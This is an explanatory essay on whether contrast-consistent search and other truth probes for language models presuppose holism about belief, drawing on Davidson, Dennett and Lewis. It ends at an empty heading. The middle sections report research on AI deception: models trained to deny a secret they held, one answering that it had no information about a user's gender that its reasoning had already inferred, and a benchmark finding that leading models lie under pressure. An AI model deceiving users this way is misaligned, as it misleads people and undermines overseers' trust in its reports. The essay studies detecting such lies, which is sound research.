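# Do truth probes that require logical consistency presuppose holism about belief?

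## What are truth probes, and what is holism about belief?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) and outputs a number meant to measure how true the model takes a sentence to be. Many truth probes learn from sentences that people have marked true or false. For others, the researcher uses no labels and looks for a pattern in which a sentence and its negation receive opposite verdicts, assuming that whatever a model uses to track truth must respect at least that much logic. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief can exist by itself or, as holists hold, only as part of a large set of attitudes that mostly fit together. A researcher who uses logic in place of labels seems to take a side in that disagreement before looking at any data.

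### From a sentence to a number

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of computations called layers. At each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" comes to include information about "New" and "Orleans". The model uses the final list for "in" to compute a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

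An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Researchers often use the list at the final token, typically the full stop, because it can contain information from the whole sentence. The probe receives only this list, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the probe's task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true.

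The simplest probes are linear. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the activation is $h$, the average activation over the training sentences is $\mu$, and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation:

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe subtracts the average, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers. With weights of 1 and −2, a centred activation of (3, 0.5) gives a total of 3 − 1 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. A total of 0 would give 0.5, and −2 would give 0.12. The weights define a line through the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that line a sentence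 falls. If true sentences fall towards one end and false ones towards the other, the line is a truth direction.

To train a supervised probe, researchers label statements like "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false, then adjust the probe's weights until its outputs are near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Such a probe might have learned only which phrasings go with truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements and nothing inside the model. After training on statements about cities and their negations, this classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. Probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer, in two sizes of Llama 2, so those probes had picked up more than phrasing.

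Labels alone do not guarantee that a probe's verdicts on a sentence and on its negation will be consistent. When the training statements all had the form "larger than" and the test statements the form "smaller than", the published accuracies were 0.07 and 0.55, and the wording classifier got every answer wrong. An accuracy of 0.07 means the probe had the statements almost perfectly backwards, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned the phrasing. Poulis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with plain negation. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

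An unsupervised probe can have exactly the same form, weights followed by a sigmoid, but nobody marks the statements. The best-known recipe is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They answer each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and search for weights that make the two outputs confident and opposite. Their reason for expecting this to find truth is that truth has logical consistency properties which few other features inside a model are likely to share. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. (The search cannot tell which end of the line is the true end, since swapping every verdict leaves the outputs just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored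 whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.)

### Why anyone would give up labels

Twelve points of accuracy is a lot to lose, and the main argument for accepting the loss is that people don't have labels for some questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that a model trained on human judgements can pick up human mistakes, or learn to produce false claims that raters like, and that this may get worse as models do work that people can't check. A supervised probe has the same problem, because if its labels encode a common misconception, its weights will too.

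Canavan and colleagues are not optimistic about the existing alternatives, though. They tested CCS and several other methods on data where another feature stood out more than truth, on training sets with imbalanced proportions of right and wrong answers, and on a mix of questions with and without settled answers. No method did reliably well on any of the three.

A separate argument starts from cases where a model's output doesn't match what the model computes internally. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to get models to continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which uses the same model's activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

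Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report a starker example. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe, tested only on logical structures absent from its training, still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in about 96% of comparisons. Most of this information was also in the model's output scores. Before answering, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and the gap between them ranked the conclusions correctly about 89% of the time. The model always answered YES because the gap was always on the YES side of the cut-off. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point. Much of the evidence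 that models have knowledge their answers don't reveal may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold, which anyone can correct without access to the model's internals.

Deliberate concealment would be harder to explain away. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hold a secret and deny it. One model, translating a diary entry into French, used feminine endings because, according to its written reasoning, the user was female. When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it again wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but answered that it had no information. A reliable truth probe would be very useful here, but the available probes did badly. On these models, the detectors that could not read the written reasoning had median accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing.

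Cooney and colleagues also run into a difficulty in testing lie detectors. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so testing a detector requires knowing what the model believes, and establishing that is already a form of lie detection. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers belief from questioning. It pressures a model to lie about something, then asks about the same thing three times without the pressure, adds two indirect questions if the matter is a yes-or-no one, and checks the answers against each other. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the benchmark's finding that even the leading models readily lied under pressure, across more than 1,500 examples. The benchmark uses no probe, but it still relies on agreement among answers to distinguish a belief from a stray output.

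### What belief in one thing requires

Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that a proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one, and that an attitude is the stance someone takes towards a proposition. One person may believe that penguins cannot fly while another doubts it and a third supposes it for the sake of argument. Credence is the graded counterpart of belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a 0.25 credence, or subjective probability, that it will rain today.

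A truth probe's output also runs from 0 to 1, but that alone doesn't make it the model's credence. The probe might instead detect whether the model represents a character in the prompt as agreeing with the claim. Whether a language model has a mind at all is also an open question. Chalmers avoids it by using a wider notion, the generalized propositional attitude, which covers even a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

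In *Holism*, Block (1998) distinguishes three positions on what else someone must believe in order to hold a given belief, such as that penguins cannot fly.

- **Atomism**: nothing in particular. A belief has its content independently of its relations to other beliefs, so a person could believe that penguins cannot fly while being wrong about everything else to do with penguins.
- **Molecularism**: a small, fixed set of things, perhaps that penguins are animals and that flying is moving through the air. Two people who share that set can share the belief, however much they differ elsewhere.
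- **Holism**: a great deal, including much about birds, wings, air and swimming, and whatever those beliefs depend on in turn. A difference almost anywhere in the web makes at least a slight difference to what the person believes about penguins.

There is a decent argument for holism, though it sounds extravagant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, and Ani thinks whales are fish too. Most people would say they still agree about salmon. Now suppose Ani's other views change gradually until she takes a "fish" to be any Earthly animal in regular contact with Martians. She and Sanjay clearly no longer share the belief, but no single change seems to have ended their agreement. The encyclopedia's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives a more general argument about words. Its premises are that some of the inferences a person draws with a word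 belong to the word's meaning, and that if some do, all do. It follows that all of them do. An atomist rejects the first premise and a molecularist the second. Block sides with neither, but he thinks the step from "some" to "all" is bad when it rests only on the lack of a principled line between the inferences that belong to the meaning and those that don't, just as the lack of an exact number of hairs separating bald people from the rest doesn't show that everyone is bald.

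The standard objection to holism is that it makes beliefs too unstable to share or revise. If someone used to think penguins could fly and now thinks they can't, their web of beliefs has changed, and so has the content of the beliefs in it. Strictly speaking, then, there is no one proposition about which they changed their mind. Many holists answer that similar content is enough for people to share or revise a belief.

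Holism in this sense is a claim about how the attitudes in the web depend on each other, and it leaves open whether they have to agree. The demand that they agree comes from interpretivism, the account of belief on which the best overall interpretation of a subject determines what that subject believes. Donald Davidson, the interpretivist most relevant here, held that an interpreter can make sense of a stranger only by finding the stranger's beliefs, desires and words largely rational when taken together.

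Representationalism identifies a belief with an internal state that carries the content and plays the right role in the system, such as being available for inference and planning. In the usual metaphor, a person who believes that penguins cannot fly has a sentence with that content in a "belief box". Interpretivists tend to be holists, but representationalism fits atomism, because each sentence could in principle be in the box without the others.

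Probing seems to be a representationalist project, since it searches for a state inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside because the behavioural evidence is limited. A language model has no clear preferences, and nobody can elicit its credences by offering it money. But coherence is also one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation. The others are accuracy, uniformity (roughly, working the same way across subject matters) and use by the model in producing its output. They treat all four as matters of degree.

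### The charge

CCS looks inside the model, as a representationalist would, and what it looks for there is something interpretivists regard as built into belief. Put together, those two facts suggest a charge of circularity:

1. The method selects for coherence. Out of all the directions in a model's activations, CCS favours one along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that fit together.
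2. Interpretivists hold that coherence is part of what belief is. A subject whose attitudes did not largely fit together would, on their view, have no beliefs to find.
3. So a researcher who runs the search and finds a coherent "belief" may only be getting back what the method put in.

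## How does contrast-consistent search use logical consistency?

Burns and colleagues use logic in CCS both to build the inputs and to define the formula that scores a candidate probe. The rest of the procedure is fairly ordinary machine learning.

### From questions to pairs of activations

Contrast-consistent search starts with a set of questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers. These can be yes and no, as for "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?", or another pair, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The researcher writes out each question $q_i$ with both answers, which gives a contrast pair, such as $x_i^+$ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and $x_i^-$ ("Are cats mammals? No"). One of the two is right, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

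The model processes each text separately, and the researcher records an activation for each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last token's activation in the last layer. They did not change the model.

These two activations differ in at least two respects. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. A search for anything that separates the two texts could easily find the word and miss the truth. To prevent this, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts, does the same for all the "No" texts, and subtracts each average from its own set:

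$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Suppose that, along some direction, the word "Yes" adds 5 to an activation, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts then have values of 6 or 4, and the "No" texts have values of 1 or −1. If half the correct answers are "yes", the averages are 5 and 0. Subtracting each set's average from its values leaves only the truth signal, 1 or −1, in both sets.

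That works because the example is balanced. If nine in ten of the right answers were "yes", subtracting the averages would also remove most of the truth signal, and a typical pair would shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2. This makes Canavan and colleagues' trouble with imbalanced training sets less surprising. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. Even with balanced data, the subtraction removes only a constant shift, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

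### Scoring a probe

The probe applies one set of weights $\theta$ and one offset $b$ to both texts, followed by the sigmoid:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b\big)$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe is doing. With labels, the loss would count wrong answers. CCS instead adds up two penalties for each pair, the consistency term and the confidence term, and averages the sum over all pairs:

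$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero exactly when the two outputs add up to 1. It expresses a rule of probability. For example, anyone who gives 0.9 to cats being mammals should give 0.1 to their not being mammals. The rule is too easy to satisfy by itself, because a probe with all its weights at zero outputs 0.5 for every text and never breaks it. The confidence term penalises that probe by adding the square of the smaller output to the loss.

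| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1. Squaring the excess of 0.1 gives a consistency loss of 0.01, and squaring the smaller output gives a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25, five times as much. The row of zeros shows why the confidence term can't work alone either. A probe that rejects every text has no confidence loss, so only the consistency term penalizes it. A total of zero would require outputs of exactly 1 and 0, which a sigmoid approaches but never reaches.

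The confidence term is better described as an assumption that the model has a definite view on each question than as a consistency requirement. Burns and colleagues suggest that it can also count as the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or false, but this seems generous. Someone who gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails is probabilistically coherent, yet the term penalizes those outputs by 0.25. Taken alone, it also gives no penalty when both outputs are 0, which is the case that excluded middle forbids. So CCS selects for decisiveness and for one law of probability, applied to one pair at a time.

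Farquhar and colleagues point out that the confidence term also rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which pushes all the outputs down. If a probe had to give the same output for every text, its loss would be lowest at 0.4, where it is 0.20, and twice as high at 0.6. They correct this by taking the smallest of four numbers, the two outputs and their distances from 1. With this correction, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same loss.

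To allow for unlucky starting weights, Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the pair provides:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]$$

For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as one answer, say "yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this rule simplifies a good deal. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the output for "Yes" exceeds the output for "No", which happens exactly when

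$$\theta \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big) > 0$$

The probe's answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. Outputs of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no" break the consistency rule badly, since they add up to 1.6 instead of 1, but the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.7 is 0.6, so the answer is still "yes". Consistency influences the choice of weights during training but isn't used to reach answers afterwards.

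Fry and colleagues also recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS probes on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, and its decoder, which produces the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, but its accuracy was 52.3%, against 97.8% for the decoder probe. The outputs may satisfy a rule that credences satisfy, but an output of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the model is 90% sure.

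### Which end is true?

In the table, the loss is the same for outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 as for 0.2 and 0.9. Swapping the two outputs changes neither term, so the loss doesn't favour a probe that gets every question right over one that gets every question wrong. More data wouldn't help, because a statement and its negation would still have opposite values if someone relabelled every truth as a falsehood and every falsehood as a truth.

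A probe can produce its own mirror image by reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$, which turns every output $p$ into $1 - p$. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, at the same cost. (If the outputs don't add up to exactly 1, the original formula does give the mirror image a slightly different cost. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which cost 0.02 instead of 0.05. That gap comes from the downward push and says nothing about truth. With the corrected confidence term both cost 0.02.)

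Burns and colleagues score whichever of the two readings is more accurate. This takes only one bit of information from the test labels, but it means that no probe can score below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored untrained probes with random weights the same way and found that they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. In Fry and colleagues' tests, random probes averaged 64%, CCS 71% and probes trained with labels 87%. A CCS accuracy of 71% is therefore less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. In a reply under Roger's post, a member of the original team objected that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS does in the settings where random probes do best, still removes four fifths of the errors. That's fair, though most settings are harder than those.

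In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose using the word "and" to find the probe's true side without any labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "Cats are reptiles" on the other. Then one must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true, regardless of which side is the true one. The researcher feeds these compound sentences to the model, and the side where the probe puts the "and" sentence is the false side.

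This works because the rule for "and", unlike the rule for "not", changes when truth and falsehood are swapped. A conjunction is true only if both parts are true, so swapping truth and falsehood throughout would turn the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". The step therefore relies on the model handling the two words correctly, and on the probe's direction still working for longer sentences. If the model handled "and" as "or", the researcher would get the labels "true" and "false" the wrong way round.

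Burns and colleagues described this step but didn't run it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. A separate experiment, *CCS on compound sentences*, gives some idea of how well the step might work in larger models. It combined answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into "and" and "or" sentences, and tested probes on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Probes trained only on simple answers correctly classified about 75% of the "and" sentences in both models, almost as many as for simple answers, but only 64% and 61% of the "or" sentences. Probes trained with labels on each kind of sentence reached about 97%.

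An accuracy of 75% would probably be enough, since the researcher needs only one bit and can take a majority vote over hundreds of sentences. But the step uses only conjunctions of one true and one false part, so if the errors cluster in those sentences, the majority could be wrong. The published accuracies don't separate these conjunctions from the other sentences.

In practice, researchers have mostly handled the sign problem in other ways. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still reports the better of the two directions. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probing, adds Platt scaling, which multiplies a probe's total by one learned number and adds another before applying the sigmoid. Researchers normally fit those two numbers to labelled examples, in which case the labels determine the sign.

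The sign can also change after someone has settled it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) looked at 70 CCS probes that had scored at least 90% on generic factual questions with no conversation beforehand. Later in longer conversations, the same probes often did worse than chance on generic questions, which means that most of their verdicts were reversed.

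### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering sentiment, topics, whether one text implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with a probe trained on labels and with the models' own "zero-shot" answers, given without worked examples in the prompt. Because some models lean heavily towards one answer, the team also calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving each cut-off until the two answers came out equally often. This raised their average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

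| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's four-point lead in that mean comes mostly from T5. Without T5 the lead would be under two points, and for RoBERTa the model's own answers were more accurate than CCS. CCS was also scored using whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each test set. Its accuracy did vary less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated answers.

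The team mainly wanted to show that CCS could find information that the models' answers don't reveal, and tried to do so chiefly with the test that put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The wrong answers were absurd, such as that a telescope works by beams that come out of the eye, or that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own answers lost almost ten points of accuracy, while CCS lost none.

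Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come simply from an unusual prompt. It doesn't establish that the model went along with the nonsense while internally keeping track of the truth. The resilience of CCS also depended on which activations they used. CCS held up with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

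Another of their tests is more convincing. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it complete sentences with nothing missing, and put the answer in the middle of the prompt, so that the model's output at the final token had no obvious bearing on the question. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7%, while the best use they could make of the output scores reached 71.6%. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when tested across the other datasets, so CCS was not just learning the quirks of each dataset separately. (How much of this success the consistency term explains is another matter, as a simpler method based on principal components averaged 70.1%.)

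Later results have been uneven. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied CCS to Llama-2-7b, using the activation at the answer itself. CCS was at least 99% accurate on simple statements about cities, translations and numerical comparisons, but only 54% accurate on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, CCS scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 67.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A newer method that also uses no labels scored 90.9% and 77.0%.

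### Why consistency was supposed to lead to truth

Burns and colleagues argue for CCS by claiming that a model's representation of truth "must satisfy logical consistency properties" and that few other features do. If both claims are right, a search for consistent features should find only a few, and truth should be among them.

Burns explained the reasoning more fully in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). True text tends to come before more true text, so representing whether a passage is accurate helps a language model predict the rest. Networks also often represent useful features as simple directions, and the search uses consistency to pick out the one that represents truth.

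Later work counts against the claim about other features. Schouten and Bloem remark that we should expect this kind of consistency from any feature with two values, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Burns's post anticipated a milder version of the problem, in which a future model might represent both what it takes to be true and what a human would say, and CCS might find either. Burns guessed that there would be only a few such candidates and suggested ways to choose between them. For example, on questions too hard for any person, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5, while one for the model's own view should give probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

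The claim that the model's representation of truth must be consistent has attracted less attention, but it matters more for the charge of circularity. A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true, but it doesn't follow that whatever a model uses to keep track of truth is consistent too. A thermometer can give two different readings for the same room, although the room has only one temperature. Farquhar and colleagues make the further assumption explicit when they restate the hypothesis: if a model represents knowledge, it probably does so as credences that follow the laws of probability. This is a claim about how coherent a system's opinions are, rather than about truth itself.

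The step is easy to miss because Burns and colleagues use "truth", "latent knowledge" and "beliefs" almost interchangeably, usually with quotation marks around "beliefs". Burns is more careful in his post, where he denies that the paper shows that current models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense". Some later work has dropped the quotation marks. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes CCS as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs", and Laurito and colleagues write of "simulated internal beliefs".

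How much the method assumes depends on whether CCS is meant to detect truth, knowledge or belief. Truths can't contradict each other, and neither can things that someone knows, since nobody can know a falsehood. If CCS is meant to detect truth or knowledge, the consistency term only excludes what was impossible anyway. But people sometimes believe contradictory things, often without noticing. A probe that uses consistency to find beliefs will tend to miss inconsistent ones, unless there is some reason why a subject's beliefs have to be mostly consistent.

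## Why do interpretivists say that belief requires a coherent web?

Davidson thought there was such a reason. He reached it by asking how anyone could come to understand a complete stranger.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson imagined an interpreter who arrives among people whose language nobody has translated. She doesn't know what any of them believe or what any of their sentences mean, but she can tell which sentences they accept as true and see what is happening around them when they speak. He called her task radical interpretation.

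Suppose a man accepts the sentence "Es regnet" whenever it rains and at no other time. An interpreter would naturally guess that the sentence means that it is raining, but it could also mean that the sun is shining, if the man always mistakes rain for sunshine. She observes only when he accepts the sentence, and from that she must work out both what it means and what he believes. Any translation will fit the evidence if she credits him with strange enough beliefs.

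Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, because she needs his beliefs to work out his meanings and his meanings to work out his beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson escaped the circle by holding one of the two fixed while studying the other. The interpreter assumes that the man is mostly right about things like the weather, so "Es regnet" has to mean that it is raining. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into the assumptions that a speaker's beliefs mostly fit the world (correspondence) and mostly fit each other (coherence).

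The interpreter needs coherence to translate words like "not". Suppose she notices that the man accepts "Es regnet" and rejects "Es regnet nicht" when it rains, does the reverse in dry weather, and also accepts one sentence and rejects the other in other pairs that differ only by "nicht". She can then translate "nicht" as "not". If he often accepted both sentences in a pair, she would have no better reason to choose "not" than "again". Burns and colleagues rely on the same regularity, but they already know which text gives the opposite answer and use it to look for something like acceptance.

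None of this yet shows that coherence is part of what belief is. A codebreaker assumes that the hidden message is grammatical because otherwise she might never crack the code, but the message could still be ungrammatical. Davidson makes a stronger claim in *Mental Events* (1970). He thinks that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about," so we have to credit people with a good deal of consistency before we can even accuse them of a mistake.

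In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tells a story, for another purpose, about a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits were birds, and swore when he heard that they weren't. Whether the man really believed that rabbits were birds seems to depend on what else he believed. If he also believed that rabbits have fur, four legs and no wings, he had made an odd mistake about classification. If he believed that they have feathers and sing in trees, he was probably using the word "rabbit" for something else, and may even have been right. If he accepted and rejected sentences about rabbits in no pattern, it is hard to see what his mistake would be about.

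Davidson concludes that we can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time, and that a belief gets its content from its place in the pattern of the person's other attitudes. He compares this with length, since assigning a length to one object makes sense only if a theory of length holds for objects in general. He thinks that if we can't find a reasonably coherent pattern in someone's attitudes and actions, we give up the chance of treating them as a person. This is constitutive rationality, the claim that a subject must be largely rational to have beliefs at all.

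Something an interpreter has to assume could still be false. Perhaps thoroughly confused believers exist and we could never make sense of them. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson always took the interpreter's standpoint when he asked about the nature of belief, so he needed a reason to think that this standpoint leaves nothing out. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes the missing premise from a later essay, where Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept most of Davidson's account of interpretation and still hold that confused subjects can have beliefs.

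### Dennett and Lewis

Daniel Dennett reaches a similar view by thinking about prediction. To predict what somebody will do, he suggests treating them as a rational agent, working out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and expecting them to act accordingly. In one of his examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who relied on physics alone could make the same prediction only by calculating the movements of every vehicle along the route. On Dennett's account, if we can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour with this strategy, it is a believer, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

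The predictor starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational, believing everything that follows from their beliefs and holding no contradictory pairs. She then relaxes this assumption as the evidence requires. Sometimes this leaves no clear answer about what someone believes, as when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks that in these cases there is no fact about exactly what they believe. He contrasts this with a stronger realism, on which the person does have particular beliefs but the strategy can't detect them. Someone who hopes that a truth probe will reveal what a model "really" believes in such cases is probably relying on the stronger realism.

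In his own essay "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis took all the physical facts about a man named Karl as given and asked what they imply about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposed constraints that the right solution should satisfy as well as possible. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly the ones we would have had in his place. So on Lewis's account, too, the person being interpreted comes out largely rational.

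Byrne quotes Lewis's question as "how do the facts determine these facts?" Lewis insisted that he wasn't asking how anyone could find out about Karl. Byrne doesn't count him as an interpretivist, because no interpreter's judgement plays any part in the answer. According to Byrne, Davidson and Dennett both think that an interpreter doesn't need to look inside the subject's head. But Lewis's physical facts include everything inside it, so someone who applied his approach to a language model would have no reason to ignore the activations.

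### Three claims about the web

"Belief requires a coherent web" can mean at least three things:

- (a) A subject has beliefs only if it has many of them.
- (b) The content of a belief depends on its relations to the subject's other beliefs.
- (c) Those relations have to be largely rational.

Davidson held all three, which is one reason people confuse them. But (a) could hold without (b), because a subject could have thousands of beliefs that each get their content separately, from a causal link to some part of the world. And (b) could hold without (c), because content could depend on bad inferences. Perhaps part of what a gambler means by "chance" is the inference from five blacks in a row to red being due. If most of his concepts worked like that, his beliefs would depend on each other for their content without being rationally related.

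Dennett's thermostat example shows how (a) and (b) can come in degrees. Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant a thermostat roughly half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He points out that the same device, connected to different equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature in particular. If an engineer gave it eyes to see people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the job of buying fuel, each addition would connect its states more to each other and to the world, and would leave fewer other things they could be about. Dennett doesn't specify when the connections become enough for belief.

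In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore take charity's requirement of rationality to imply that a believer must have many beliefs. This seems to need a further premise, because a creature with exactly one belief, and a true one, would have only true beliefs and no conflicts among them. The closure principle, on which a subject believes everything that follows from its beliefs, does imply many beliefs. Anyone who believes that it is raining would also have to believe that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on. But nobody satisfies closure, and Dennett treats it as an idealisation.

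For truth probes, it matters more whether (c) depends on (b). In its strongest form, (b) implies that any change in the web slightly changes every belief in it. The rationality requirement in (c) doesn't need this, because it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. Someone with a thousand beliefs, twenty of which conflict with others, could acquire one more conflict and remain largely rational, and nothing in (c) implies that her unrelated beliefs, say about penguins, have changed. Even someone who thinks that each internal state gets its content separately could say that such a state counts as a belief only in a subject who reasons tolerably well.

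Davidson may not have held the strongest form of (b). Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes him as saying, "My form of holism is mainly a logical constraint," though Malpas thinks that Davidson's ideas lead to something more far-reaching. But Davidson's argument for (c) does use some form of (b). It assumes that a complete lack of pattern would leave the man in the bar with "rabbit" beliefs that weren't about anything. If content had nothing to do with pattern, he would have definite but badly confused beliefs about rabbits. Someone who rejects (b) entirely can still accept (c), but needs another argument for it.

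### Can belief do without rationality?

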